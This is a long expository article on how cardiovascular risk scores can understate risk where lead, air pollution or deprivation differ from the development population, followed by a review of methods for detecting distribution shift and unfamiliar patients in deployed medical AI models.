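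To build such a score, researchers follow thousands of people for years and record who has an event. A regression then gives each input a weight. Together, the weighted inputs determine the patient's relative hazard, h, which is the patient's rate of events divided by an average person's. The formula also needs a baseline, S, the share of average people who go ten years without an event:

10-year risk = 1 − S^h

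If S is 0.95, an average patient has a risk of 5%, and a patient with twice the hazard has a risk of 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%.

If polluted air in some town multiplies everyone's hazard by 1.5, the true risks of these two patients are 7.4% and 14.3%, but the score still gives 5% and 9.8%. It ranks the patients correctly but understates both risks by about a third. The error comes from S, which reflects the original participants' living conditions, including their air and water.

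Scores can also be miscalibrated for reasons unrelated to pollution. In their first validation, in a population similar to the one used to develop them, the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk among people whose predicted 10-year risk was 7.5% or more.

### Adding metals to the score

In *Use of biomarkers of metals to improve prediction performance of cardiovascular disease*, Fansler, Bakulski and colleagues (2024) measured how much adding data on metals improves a risk score's predictions. They studied 7,085 adults aged 40 or over from NHANES, the American health survey, of whom 420 died of cardiovascular disease during an average follow-up of 8.8 years. They fitted their models to a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

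Blood lead predicted these deaths even after adjustment for the traditional inputs. The hazard ratio was 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.59) for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of blood lead. The hazard ratio for blood cadmium was 1.21. Some of that association may reflect past smoking, because cigarette smoke contains cadmium and the models included current but not past smoking. None of the urinary metals was significantly associated with these deaths.

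The result for lead fits earlier research. *Toxic heavy metal exposure and heart health* (Cheema, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2018 meta-analysis that linked arsenic, lead, cadmium and copper to cardiovascular disease, with relative risks between 1.23 and 2.22.

But adding the metals to the score barely improved how well it ranked people by risk. Fansler and colleagues measured this with the C-index, which extends the AUC to events that happen at different times. The C-index is the share of pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the person who died of cardiovascular disease first, counting only pairs for which the records show who that was. Adding blood lead, cadmium and mercury raised the C-index from 0.845 to 0.847, so the model ranked two more pairs in every thousand correctly.

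They also reported the net reclassification index (NRI), which is the sum of two differences. The first is the share of people who died of cardiovascular disease whose predicted risk rose when they added the metals to the model, minus the share whose predicted risk fell. The second is the share of everyone else whose predicted risk fell, minus the share whose predicted risk rose. The NRI can therefore range from −2 to 2.

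| Method | Inputs added | C-index before | C-index after | NRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | Blood metals | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.23 |
| Cox regression | Blood and urinary metals | 0.845 | 0.843 | 0.21 |
| Cox regression | The same, with squares and interactions | 0.845 | 0.773 | 0.35 |
| Elastic net | Blood metals | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | Blood metals | 0.833 | 0.826 | −0.18 |

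According to the abstract, the NRI of 0.23 means that 23% of participants received a more accurate prediction. This is a mistake, because the random forest has a negative NRI, and a share of participants can't be negative. An NRI of 0.23 could arise if predicted risk rose for 60% of those who died of cardiovascular disease and fell for 40%, while it fell for 51.5% of the others and rose for 48.5%. The test half contained 209 cardiovascular deaths and 3,334 other people, so in that case the net share whose predicted risk moved in the right direction would be only 4%.

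The NRI also gives the same weight to every change in predicted risk, so a change from 10.0% to 10.1% counts as much as one from 10% to 30%. It can therefore rise while the model gets worse. When the researchers added squares and interactions of all the metals, the NRI rose to 0.35 but the C-index fell to 0.773. The high NRI for elastic net, a regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors, should be read with particular caution because the researchers used the test data to choose one of the model's settings.

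### Two readings of a small gain

Leaving metals out of a heart-risk score probably makes little difference to how well it ranks ordinary American patients by risk. Age, blood pressure and diabetes already separate most people who will soon die of heart disease from those who won't, and some of lead's effect may pass through blood pressure, which the score includes. The gain from adding blood metals was larger when Fansler and colleagues used the older, cruder Framingham score, with the C-index rising from 0.680 to 0.707 in women and from 0.771 to 0.776 in men.

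But the study does not test how a score developed elsewhere performs in a contaminated town, because its training and test halves came from the same population, whose exposure was low. The median blood lead was 1.41 µg/dL, and half of the participants in the training data had levels between 0.93 and 2.19. If the logarithms of these levels follow a bell curve, only about 2% of participants were more than two standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to about 5 µg/dL. Even large errors for these few people would hardly change the C-index for the whole sample.

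A rough calculation shows how large the errors could be elsewhere, such as in a town where the typical blood lead is 5 µg/dL. If the hazard ratio of 1.40 reflects an effect of lead and holds in the town, and nothing else differs, two standard deviations multiply the hazard by 1.40², or 1.96. A resident with a predicted risk of 10%, which is correct for someone with average American exposure, then has a true risk of 1 − 0.90^1.96, or about 19%. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio gives a range of 15% to 23%. If all residents had the same blood lead, the C-index would not reveal the problem.

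The calculation becomes unreliable at higher levels. At a blood lead of 40 µg/dL, more than five standard deviations above the American average, the same formula would multiply the hazard by about six. Almost nobody in the survey had a level that high, so there is too little data to confirm the figure.

Adding a metal to a risk score can also introduce an error, as in the case of mercury. In the survey, people with more mercury in their blood had fewer cardiovascular deaths (hazard ratio 0.80). Fansler and colleagues note that seafood could confound the association, since people who eat more fish take in more mercury but may be healthier for other reasons. A small-scale gold miner who inhales mercury vapour gets no such benefit. If his blood mercury were two standard deviations above the American average, a model with this hazard ratio would still lower his predicted risk from 10% to about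 6.5%.

### What recalibration would repair

If everyone in the contaminated town had the same blood lead, local recalibration would solve the problem. Researchers would compare predicted with actual events and replace the baseline S with a local one. A patient who had scored 10% would then score 19%, even if no one knew that lead was the cause.

If exposure varies within the town, recalibration corrects only the average, as it would for pattern X. Suppose 1,000 residents have a predicted risk of 10%, but half have a blood lead of 5 µg/dL and a true risk of 19%. The group will have about 143 events instead of 100, and recalibration will raise everyone's prediction to 14%. If doctors prescribe a drug to patients above 12%, the exposed half will now receive it, but so will the other half, who don't need it. If the threshold is 15%, nobody will receive it, just as before recalibration.

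Recalibration is also slow, because a 10-year risk takes ten years to check directly. Researchers can use shorter follow-up, but they then need more patients to observe enough events. The exposure may also change during follow-up. Luo, Craver and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Deprivation, Race and Ethnicity, and Income in Air Pollution*, cite estimates that the average American level of PM2.5 (airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across) fell from roughly 15 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) in 2000 to 8 in 2016. A baseline risk estimated from events in those years would reflect dirtier air than patients breathe now.

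### Poor neighbourhoods in Ohio

The strongest evidence that a widely used score fails in some places comes from northeastern Ohio. Dalton, Perzynski and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Varies by Neighborhood Socioeconomic Position*, compared the Pooled Cohort Equations with the records of 109,793 patients over five years. Dalton said in the interview *Cardiovascular Prediction Tool Underestimated Risk In Poor Socioeconomic Groups* that the score was accurate for patients from affluent areas, but that events in disadvantaged areas were up to two to three times as frequent as predicted.

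The researchers also built an index of neighbourhood disadvantage from census data on income, education, health insurance, public assistance, race and family structure. Cardiovascular Business' *Prediction model underestimates CV risk in disadvantaged neighborhoods* reports that the Pooled Cohort Equations explained 10% of the variation in event rates between census tracts, while the index explained 32%. The index gives all residents of a tract the same value, so it cannot distinguish a healthy 40-year-old from a 75-year-old smoker next door. Its stronger result across tracts therefore does not make it the better predictor for an individual patient.

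Dalton named lead and air pollutants among the possible causes, along with poor access to healthy food, safe places to exercise and preventive care. In a later letter, Perzynski, Rothberg and colleagues from the same team added chronic stress, violence, racism and unemployment. They argued that neighbourhood disadvantage was a reasonable stand-in until researchers understood the mechanisms better.

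Smoking could also account for part of the gap. The Pooled Cohort Equations include only current smoking, so they treat a man who quit last year after four decades of heavy smoking as a non-smoker. If such people are more common in poor neighbourhoods, the score will be too low there even if the air and water are clean.

Lead alone probably cannot explain the whole excess. Based on the hazard ratio from Fansler and colleagues, typical blood lead would have to be about 5 µg/dL to double the event rate and about 11 to triple it. Adults in Ohio are unlikely to have averaged that much when the study enrolled patients, between 2007 and 2010. This argument isn't conclusive, because a single blood test mainly reflects recent exposure and many older residents grew up with far more lead. The Ohio study is therefore direct evidence that a score can understate risk in a whole class of neighbourhoods,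 but it only suggests that pollution is a reason.

### Separating polluted air from poverty

People with less money often live in dirtier air, which makes it hard to tell whether their extra risk comes from poverty or pollution. In *Association between cumulative social risk, particulate matter environmental pollutant exposure* (Canterbury, Echouffo-Tcheugui and colleagues, 2020), researchers followed 1,933 people around Pittsburgh for a median of 8.3 years. They gave each person one point for each of four social risks: belonging to a racial minority, living alone, having a low income and lacking a high-school diploma. Average PM2.5 at home was 15.6 µg/m³ for people with no points and 16.3 µg/m³ for those with three or more.

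Each standard deviation increase in PM2.5 was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.19 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.41) for death or a cardiovascular event, after adjustment for the usual risk factors. People with at least two points had 2.34 times the hazard of people with none, and adjusting for PM2.5 reduced this ratio to 2.16. Canterbury and colleagues conclude that PM2.5 accounts for about 13% of the extra risk.

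That share may be too high. One standard deviation of PM2.5 in Pittsburgh was only 0.8 µg/m³, so the association would imply nearly nine times the risk if it held over a difference of 10 µg/m³. It is more plausible that PM2.5 was partly a proxy for other features of a neighbourhood, such as traffic noise or poor housing, or that the estimate, based on only 137 events, was high by chance.

Luo and colleagues had far more data, with 210,554 participants from across the United States, 954 heart attacks and 1,407 strokes. They estimated how risk changes when PM2.5 rises from 6 to 10 µg/m³. For stroke, the hazard ratio was 1.13 in less deprived areas, with a confidence interval that included 1, meaning no effect, and 2.57 in more deprived areas. For heart attacks, the corresponding ratios were 1.20 and 3.39.

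If these estimates are right, a score that includes PM2.5 would need to weight it differently depending on how deprived the area is. For someone with a 5% risk of stroke in clean air, the dirtier air would raise the risk to 5.6% in a less deprived area and to 12% in a more deprived one. A single weight between the two would overestimate the first risk and underestimate the second.

Two limitations cast doubt on the size of the difference. Luo and colleagues knew only the first three digits of each participant's zip code, which can cover a whole city, so they could not tell who lived beside a motorway. They also identified heart attacks and strokes from electronic health records, which showed lower rates of both in the more deprived group, possibly because that group was younger or received more of its care at hospitals whose records the study did not have.

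### Scores that include the neighbourhood

Developers could use a patient's neighbourhood as a proxy for unmeasured exposures. The American Heart Association's newer score, PREVENT, has an optional version that uses a deprivation index based on the patient's zip code, according to *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (2026). About 80% of the people in PREVENT's data were White, and the version with the index is based on a smaller subset of them all.

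Neighbourhood data have so far improved predictions for individuals only slightly. In *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health*, Xia, An and colleagues (2024) pooled four American cohorts with 26,316 participants and 2,673 cardiovascular events. Adding neighbourhood education, poverty and unemployment to the Pooled Cohort Equations improved calibration modestly but did not improve how well the equations ranked participants by risk. When they also added each person's own education, income and employment, the C-index, a measure of ranking, rose by 0.005 in Black participants. *Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes* also reports little benefit for models built on health records.

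These results seem to conflict with the Ohio study because the two kinds of study measured different things. Before adding the neighbourhood data, Xia and colleagues fitted a new model to their own participants, with the Pooled Cohort Equations as an input. This step recalibrates the score, so it can remove an overall error. Dalton and colleagues compared the original predictions, which a clinic would use, with what happened to patients. The four cohorts were also made up of volunteers in long-running research, who may differ from the patients of an ordinary hospital.

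Area data are an imprecise substitute for personal data. Xia and colleagues found little agreement between people's own circumstances and those of their neighbourhoods, with a kappa of 0.21 for income and 0.01 for unemployment. Area data on exposure would have the same limitation, since two neighbours can have very different blood lead levels if one of them repairs car batteries.

Doctors can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring the damage directly. A coronary calcium CT scan shows hardened deposits in the heart's arteries, whether lead, smoking or anything else contributed to them. But *Coronary Artery Calcium Scans by Area Deprivation Index*, a study of a large American health system, found that patients from more deprived neighbourhoods were less likely to have the scan, although those who did were more likely to have calcium. If doctors scan only the sickest patients from those neighbourhoods,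 that partly explains the higher rate of calcium.

Exposure data can be much more useful when the exposure varies widely within the data. In *Predictions of City-based Respiratory Hospital Visits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast daily outpatient visits for respiratory disease in Beijing, where air quality changes from day to day. Removing the air-pollution index from their model increased its typical error by 44%. The model predicts visits to a city's hospitals, not any patient's risk. The method also worked in Tianjin and Chongqing, but the researchers built new versions for those cities, so the results don't show whether a model trained on Beijing's air would work elsewhere.

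### Predicting who has raised blood lead

Blood tests for lead would address the problem more directly than neighbourhood data, but few clinics can test everyone. A model could help them choose whom to test. Potash, Ghani and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning*, developed a model that predicts which children in Chicago will have a blood lead level of at least 6 µg/dL. The city used it to offer home inspections before children were poisoned, but its predictions could also guide blood tests.

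The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs include the age and condition of the child's housing, census data and the results of earlier blood tests nearby. The researchers trained it on 194,786 children and tested it on a later group from low-income families, 4.9% of whom had raised lead. The AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a simpler regression. Among the 5% of children with the highest predicted risk, 15.5% had raised lead, about twice the share in the regression's top 5%.

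These figures would make the model useful for deciding which children to test first but poor at ruling out raised lead. In a group of 1,000 such children, about 49 have raised lead. Testing the 50 at highest risk would find about 8 of them, and testing the top 200 would find about 20. A doctor who didn't test children with low scores would miss most of the cases.

The model also provides a real example of prevalence shift. Between the children born in 2010 and those born in 2013, the share with raised lead fell from 8.5% to 4.9%. The share of correct predictions among the top 5% fell from 22.5% to about 15%, while the AUC stayed stable or improved.

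In the pilot, the city offered inspections to 478 families but completed only 27. Inspectors found lead-paint hazards in 20 of those homes (74%), compared with an estimated 57% of homes in the study population. With so few inspections, the difference could be due to chance.

Other models of this type serve narrower purposes. *Predicting Low-Level Childhood Lead Exposure in Metro Atlanta Using Ensemble Machine Learning* describes a model that estimates the number of exposed children in each square of a map, which could help a health department choose which neighbourhoods to prioritise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal evaluation of a clinical prediction model*, predict whether blood lead will rise again in patients with lead poisoning, so their model is useful only after diagnosis.

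The Chicago model would be hard to copy in the places that most need it. Its most important input was the typical blood lead of other children in the same census tract over the previous three years. The city could calculate this because it had about 2.5 million test results going back to 1995. *Predicting blood lead in Uruguayan children* cites an estimate that one in three children worldwide has a blood lead of at least 5 µg/dL, and many of them probably live where no such records exist. Housing data would also miss adults exposed to lead at work or through herbal medicines.

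Where there are no earlier tests, a health service would learn more at first from testing a random sample of residents than from a model trained in Chicago. If 30% of residents had raised lead levels, 100 tests would be enough to estimate that share to within about nine percentage points.

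## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar patients and shifted data

Random blood tests help only if someone already suspects lead. To catch a hazard that nobody suspects, a hospital would need software that raises an alarm from data the hospital already collects. Researchers have built two kinds. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags individual patients who look unlike the training population, while a shift test checks whether recent patients differ as a group from earlier ones. A doctor can act on an OOD flag during the visit by asking about the patient's work or ordering a blood test. A shift alarm doesn't identify a particular patient, so someone has to find out what changed.

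### Flagging a single patient

A simple OOD detector measures how far a new patient's features, the numbers into which a model converts an image, lie from those of the training patients. Let φ(x) stand for the features of patient x. The cosine similarity of two lists, cos(a, b), is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the model and store their features.
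2. For a new patient x, find the most similar stored image and calculate the distance d(x) = 1 − max cos(φ(x), φ(xᵢ)), where the maximum runs over all stored images xᵢ.
3. Repeat the calculation for familiar patients whose images the model did not train on, and set a threshold that only 5% of them exceed.
4. Flag the new patient if d(x) is above the threshold.

Suppose there are only two features and one training patient, at (3, 4). A new patient at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and a distance of 0.04. A patient at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 and a distance of 1. The distance depends entirely on what the features record, so if training has made a TB model insensitive to nodules a few millimetres across, silicosis may barely change a patient's features.

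Even a good detector raises many false alarms when exposure is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are exposed, and the detector flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It flags 16 exposed patients, misses four, and flags 49 unexposed patients, so about 25% of its flags are correct. If only 2 in 1,000 are exposed, about 3% are correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to a question about the patient's job, but not if it leads to a CT scan.

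A sensitivity of 80% is also optimistic. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, compared detectors on four sets of medical images: two of skin diseases, one of bowel tissue and one of breast tissue. They trained a model on some of the categories in each set and treated the rest as unfamiliar. In the largest split, the model was trained on 40 skin diseases and tested on 158 others. The table gives averages over the four sets, and its last column applies them to the 20 exposed patients, assuming that an exposure is as easy to detect as an unseen disease.

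| Detector | AUC | Unfamiliar cases flagged at 5% false alarms | Exposed patients flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's highest probability | 0.73 | 18% | 4 |
| OODD, which adapts to incoming images | 0.76 | 27% | 5 |
| OODD with CHILD | 0.82 | 40% | 8 |

The 5% column contains values converted from the published error rates using their usual definition. The results varied widely between image sets. With CHILD, the detector flagged 78% of the unfamiliar bowel images but only 23% of the breast images.

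### Asking a doctor about doubtful cases

CHILD improves an existing detector by using doctors' diagnoses of a few patients. The detector gives each patient a score, which is high for familiar images. CHILD records these scores and continually recalculates the boundary that best separates the low ones from the high ones. When a score falls just on the familiar side of the boundary, a doctor diagnoses the patient, up to a limit of 5% of patients. The diagnoses focus on that side because accepting an unfamiliar case as familiar is the more dangerous mistake.

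If the doctor's diagnosis is on the model's list of diseases, CHILD stores the patient's features as familiar, and otherwise as unfamiliar. For each later patient, it finds the highest similarity to a confirmed familiar case, S₁, and to a confirmed unfamiliar case, S₂. The corrected score is

s + 0.08 × (S₁ − S₂ + H)

H is zero unless at least one similarity reaches 0.8. It is then +1 if the patient is closer to a familiar case and −1 if closer to an unfamiliar one. For a patient with S₁ = 0.6 and S₂ = 0.9, the method would subtract 0.104 from the score, which makes a flag more likely.

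Most of the improvement came from the diagnoses rather than from carefully choosing patients. When Ye and colleagues chose patients at random but kept the rest of the method, the AUC was 0.814, compared with 0.819 for the full version. On one set of skin images, the benefit nearly levelled off once doctors had reviewed about 1% of cases, so a clinic could benefit from a small number of reviews.

These results assume that the doctors are right, because the researchers used the image sets' own labels in place of doctors' answers. In a clinic where doctors mistake silicosis for TB, CHILD would store the miner's X-ray as a confirmed familiar case. H would then be positive for similar X-rays, so CHILD would be less likely to flag the next miner with silicosis. This follows from the formula, but nobody has tested it.

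A correct flag may also be of little use, because the model can diagnose unfamiliar patients correctly and misdiagnose familiar ones. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose the model misdiagnoses half of the 20 exposed patients and 5% of the other 980, which makes 59 mistakes. If the flags are unrelated to mistakes within each group, about 10 of the 65 flagged patients have a wrong diagnosis. The other 49 mistakes are not flagged, so a hospital that trusted unflagged diagnoses would miss most of the model's mistakes.

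### Testing whether a group has changed

A group of patients can be unusual even if none of its members is. If the training data contain a few X-rays with scattered nodules, one more is unremarkable, but a hundred in a row would be unusual. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch et al., 2022) made this point and found that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection misses shifts towards a subgroup. Each image resembles some of the training images, so a detector that looks for outliers does not flag it.

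Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested three methods that compare whole groups. The most successful trains a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones:

1. Collect old images, for example from the model's validation, and new ones from the clinic. Divide each collection into a training part and a test part.
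2. Train a classifier on the training parts to predict whether an image is old or new. This requires no diagnoses.
3. Run the classifier on the test parts and calculate the difference between the average scores, t = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yⱼ), where f is the classifier's raw score, the xᵢ are m old images and the yⱼ are m new ones.
4. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculate t each time. Raise an alarm if the real value is more extreme than 95% of the shuffled ones.

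If the old and new images come from the same distribution, the classifier will do no better than chance, and t will be close to zero. The method gives a false alarm in about 5% of tests.

The researchers used 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California, taken to check for eye damage from diabetes. They simulated each change by restricting the new group to one kind of patient or image. The table shows how often the test detected each change after training on 1,000 images.

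| New group | 10 test images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other conditions, such as glaucoma | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Only images of merely adequate quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Only one ethnic group | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Only women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detection rate for women was no better than the false-alarm rate. It reached 79% only when the researchers trained the classifier on 30,000 images. Images too poor for a doctor to read were far easier to detect, and detecting them took only 100 training images and about 50 test images. Unlike the other groups, images of this kind were absent from the original data.

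The glaucoma group is the closest parallel to silicosis, because a second disease changes the image the model interprets. The diabetes model's sensitivity was 82% in patients with other conditions and 58% in those without, while its specificity was 96% and 98%, respectively. Koch and colleagues suggest that the model may have had difficulty distinguishing the diseases. The shift test would easily detect such a group, but it would not show that sensitivity had risen and specificity had fallen. The test missed a shift in patients' sex, which was less important because the model was equally sensitive in women and men.

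Groups that were rare in the original data were easier to detect, which is also encouraging. The test needed 2,000 training images to detect a clinic with only Latin American patients, who made up most of the original data, but no more than 500 to detect one with only African American or Asian patients. People with heavy exposures should usually be among the easier groups to detect.

### How many patients a shift test needs

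In these simulations, every patient in the new group had the changed characteristic. That might be true of patients at a clinic for miners, but most exposures affect only part of a population. When the researchers mixed different proportions of low-quality images into the new group, smaller proportions were harder to detect.

In the invented example, pattern X rose from 5.0% to 7.4% of the population when the exposed share reached about 12%. If its earlier frequency were known exactly, a test that counted only pattern X would need about 800 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the exposed share rose only to 2%, as in the false-alarm example, the frequency would reach 5.4% and the test would need about 30,000 patients. Clinics that did not know which pattern to count would probably need more. A small clinic might therefore wait years for an alarm about an exposure that affects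 2% of its patients.

Whether a test raises an alarm also depends on which data it compares patients with. If every patient a mining clinic has seen since installing the software has breathed silica, comparing this month's patients with last month's will show no change. The clinic would have to compare its patients with the training or validation data, which a commercial developer may not share. But that comparison would also pick up differences in X-ray machines and patients' ages, which could trigger an alarm even if silica had no effect.

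### Real changes at hospitals around Toronto

The arrival of COVID-19 was a real change of a related kind, because it added a new cause of lung shadows among patients already being examined with existing software. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto. They tracked the average AUC of a model designed to detect 14 kinds of abnormality, and ran a test for data shift on the images and the model's outputs.

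The average AUC hardly changed during the first wave, but the shift test detected a change after a delay. The pandemic also changed who came to hospital, so this result may have reflected a different mix of patients as well as the shadows caused by the virus.

A steady average AUC is therefore weak reassurance, partly because it can hide larger changes for individual abnormalities. When the researchers simulated an increase in the share of patients from one hospital site, average measures of accuracy changed by less than 3%, but accuracy for individual abnormalities changed more. The problem would be worse for silicosis if it were not among the 14 abnormalities, because the average would not include it at all.

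The sample size mattered here too. With 500 X-rays in each group, the test never detected an increase in the share of men, however large, but with 4,000 it detected an increase of 40%. Sensitivity also varied in ways that the researchers could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar monitor on hospital records instead of images. The study used data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals and a model that uses 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, to predict death within two weeks. The monitor compared the distribution of the model's outputs between groups of patients. The study shares several authors and some hospitals with the X-ray study, so the two are not fully independent.

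The monitor detected differences in patients' age and in whether they came from nursing homes or other hospitals. It also raised an alarm when the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not when they moved one in the other direction. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). These changes were harmful, and the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

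The monitor raised no overall alarm for two real changes: a switch at two hospitals to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the pandemic. It missed the pandemic when the researchers compared whole periods, but it raised an alarm in April 2020 when they examined the data in 14-day windows. Short windows should also help detect sudden poisonings, such as those caused by the contamination of Iran's opium supply, but each window contains fewer patients, which makes a small change harder to find.

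The blood-test result is less encouraging for metals. The monitor responded when doctors changed which tests they ordered, but doctors who do not suspect lead order the same tests as before, so the records may change little and the monitor may not respond.

Subasri and colleagues also report that updating the model after each alarm raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. Updating may well have helped, but probably not by that much. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had an AUC of at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. But the same paper reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for various groups of diagnoses in test data from 2019 and 2020.

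### Artificially worsened patients

Researchers can also test a model before anyone uses it, by constructing patient records that show a plainly dangerous condition and checking whether the predicted risk rises. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues did this with models that predict death in hospital and others that predict five-year survival from breast or lung cancer.

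One of their methods was gradient ascent, which changes a patient's values in small steps. At each step it calculates how a chosen quantity g, such as the predicted risk, responds to every input, and then moves the inputs in the direction that increases it most:

new x = x + α × ∇g(x)

Here ∇g(x) is the list of those responses and α sets the size of the step. The method can generate test patients automatically, including patients with combinations of values that are rare in real records. Doctors guided the evaluation, which used four datasets.

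*Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, Virginia Tech's account of the study, reports that the models predicting death in hospital failed to recognise 66% of injuries. TechTarget adds that these models gave no alerts for abnormally slow breathing or low blood sugar, and that they overestimated the risk from moderate injuries but underestimated it for severe ones. The 66% depends on which test cases the researchers chose, so a hospital using the models would not necessarily miss two-thirds of its critically injured patients.

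This finding also exposes a weakness in monitors that examine only a model's outputs. If blood sugar falls to a dangerous level but the predicted risk does not change, the outputs contain no sign of the problem. A monitor that examined the inputs could still detect it.

Developers could adapt the method to toxic exposures. For example, they could take the record of a patient with abdominal pain, lower the haemoglobin, raise the white cell count to levels seen in the Tehran lead patients, and check what the model predicts. But such tests cover only exposures that somebody has thought of, and they require a realistic combination of findings. A test record for carbon monoxide poisoning would need to keep a normal oxygen reading. If a developer lowered the reading to make the patient look sicker, the test would not show whether the model can recognise the poisoning when the reading is normal.

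### Monitoring by betting

The shift tests described so far use a fixed method to compare two groups. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a monitor that updates its estimate of what has changed with each new case. It needs a stream of cases and a small calibration set from before the change, but no diagnoses.

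Before each new case, the algorithm uses past cases to estimate when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to separate those before it from those after it. The classifier becomes a scoring function, f, which should be high for changed cases. The algorithm then places a hypothetical bet that the new case, X, will score above the average of the calibration cases, Z₁ to Zₘ. The return on the bet is

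r = f(X) − (1/m) Σ f(Zᵢ)

and the total winnings, M, grow or shrink according to

new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λr)

where λ is the size of the bet. If M is 10, λ is 0.5, the new case scores 0.8 and the calibration average is 0.3, then r is 0.5 and M rises to 11 × 1.25, or 13.75. If the case scores only 0.1, r is −0.2 and M falls to 9.9. When nothing has changed, bets have an average return of about zero, so large winnings are evidence of a change. An alarm threshold of 500 should give at least 500 cases on average before a false alarm. The mathematical guarantee holds exactly only as the calibration set becomes very large, but in the experiments 30 cases were enough.

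This approach reduces the blind spot that Hallberg Szabadváry demonstrated with a fixed score, because the scoring function can change. The researchers tested the approach on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes drafted by AI software at the University of California, San Francisco. In all three, monitors that learned what to look for detected the change faster than most monitors with a fixed target.

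One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the data. When the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, it produced questions about yellow beaks. A hospital version might find that more notes mention a particular factory, which would help explain an alarm that usually doesn't reveal its cause. Zhou and colleagues caution that such questions can identify something that is only correlated with the real cause. The changes in the review and bird experiments were also much larger than most exposures would produce, and questions about doctors' notes can't identify a factory that the notes never mention.

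### Combining predictions with a few true diagnoses

Detecting a pure change in meaning requires some confirmed diagnoses, as the theory showed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number needed by adding predictions from a second model.

The second model guesses the correct answer for every case. Its guesses give a rough estimate of the first model's error rate, and the cases with true answers show how far that estimate is off:

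error rate = η × (error by the guesses, unlabelled cases) + (true error, labelled cases) − η × (error by the guesses, labelled cases)

The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the second model's guesses. Suppose η is 1 and the guesses put the error rate at 12% among 1,500 unlabelled patients and 10% among 100 labelled ones. If the true error rate among the labelled patients is 25%, the estimate is 12 + 25 − 10, or 27%. Without true diagnoses, a hospital would have estimated 12%. The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a better second model makes it more precise.

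The monitor raises an alarm when the average error since monitoring began is clearly above a limit, set at the original error rate plus a tolerance. In the main experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. When the researchers gradually added noise to everyday images, the true error crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled cases at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm.

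The guesses therefore saved about 40 steps, a useful but modest gain. At 16 cases per step, about 2,560 cases still passed between the harmful change and the alarm. The researchers allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would probably lengthen the delay. They also tested the method on question answering and telecommunications, but not on patients.

Averaging since the start makes a late change slower to detect. If the error rate jumps by 10 percentage points after 900 quiet steps, the average takes another 900 steps to rise by 5 points. Errors in a small group can also go undetected. If 2% of patients are exposed and the model misdiagnoses all of them, the overall error rate rises by at most 2 points, which would never trigger an alarm with a tolerance of 5 points. A hospital could avoid this by monitoring miners or residents of a contaminated area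 separately, but it would first have to identify them.

### Slow changes and faulty measurements

An exposure that builds up over years may never produce a sudden change in the data. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) designed a method to estimate a model's accuracy during gradual shifts. It matches each new case to similar cases from the previous period, follows the matches back to the labelled training data, and uses those labels to estimate accuracy. When the matches lead to conflicting labels, it requests true labels for the most uncertain cases. The method estimated accuracy better than earlier methods on artificial data, altered images and decades of American yearbook portraits.

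The method assumes that similar cases in consecutive periods have similar probabilities of each answer. Taken literally, the formula requires identical findings to keep exactly the same probabilities, so it assumes that the meaning of pattern X never changes, even slowly. The requested labels could correct the estimate, but only if the method requested them for patients with pattern X, and its predictions for those patients might not look uncertain.

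Data can also change because of faulty measurement. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, or because a failed database link replaces their activity with zeros. The recorded numbers look alike in both cases, but customers are more likely to cancel only if they really listen less.

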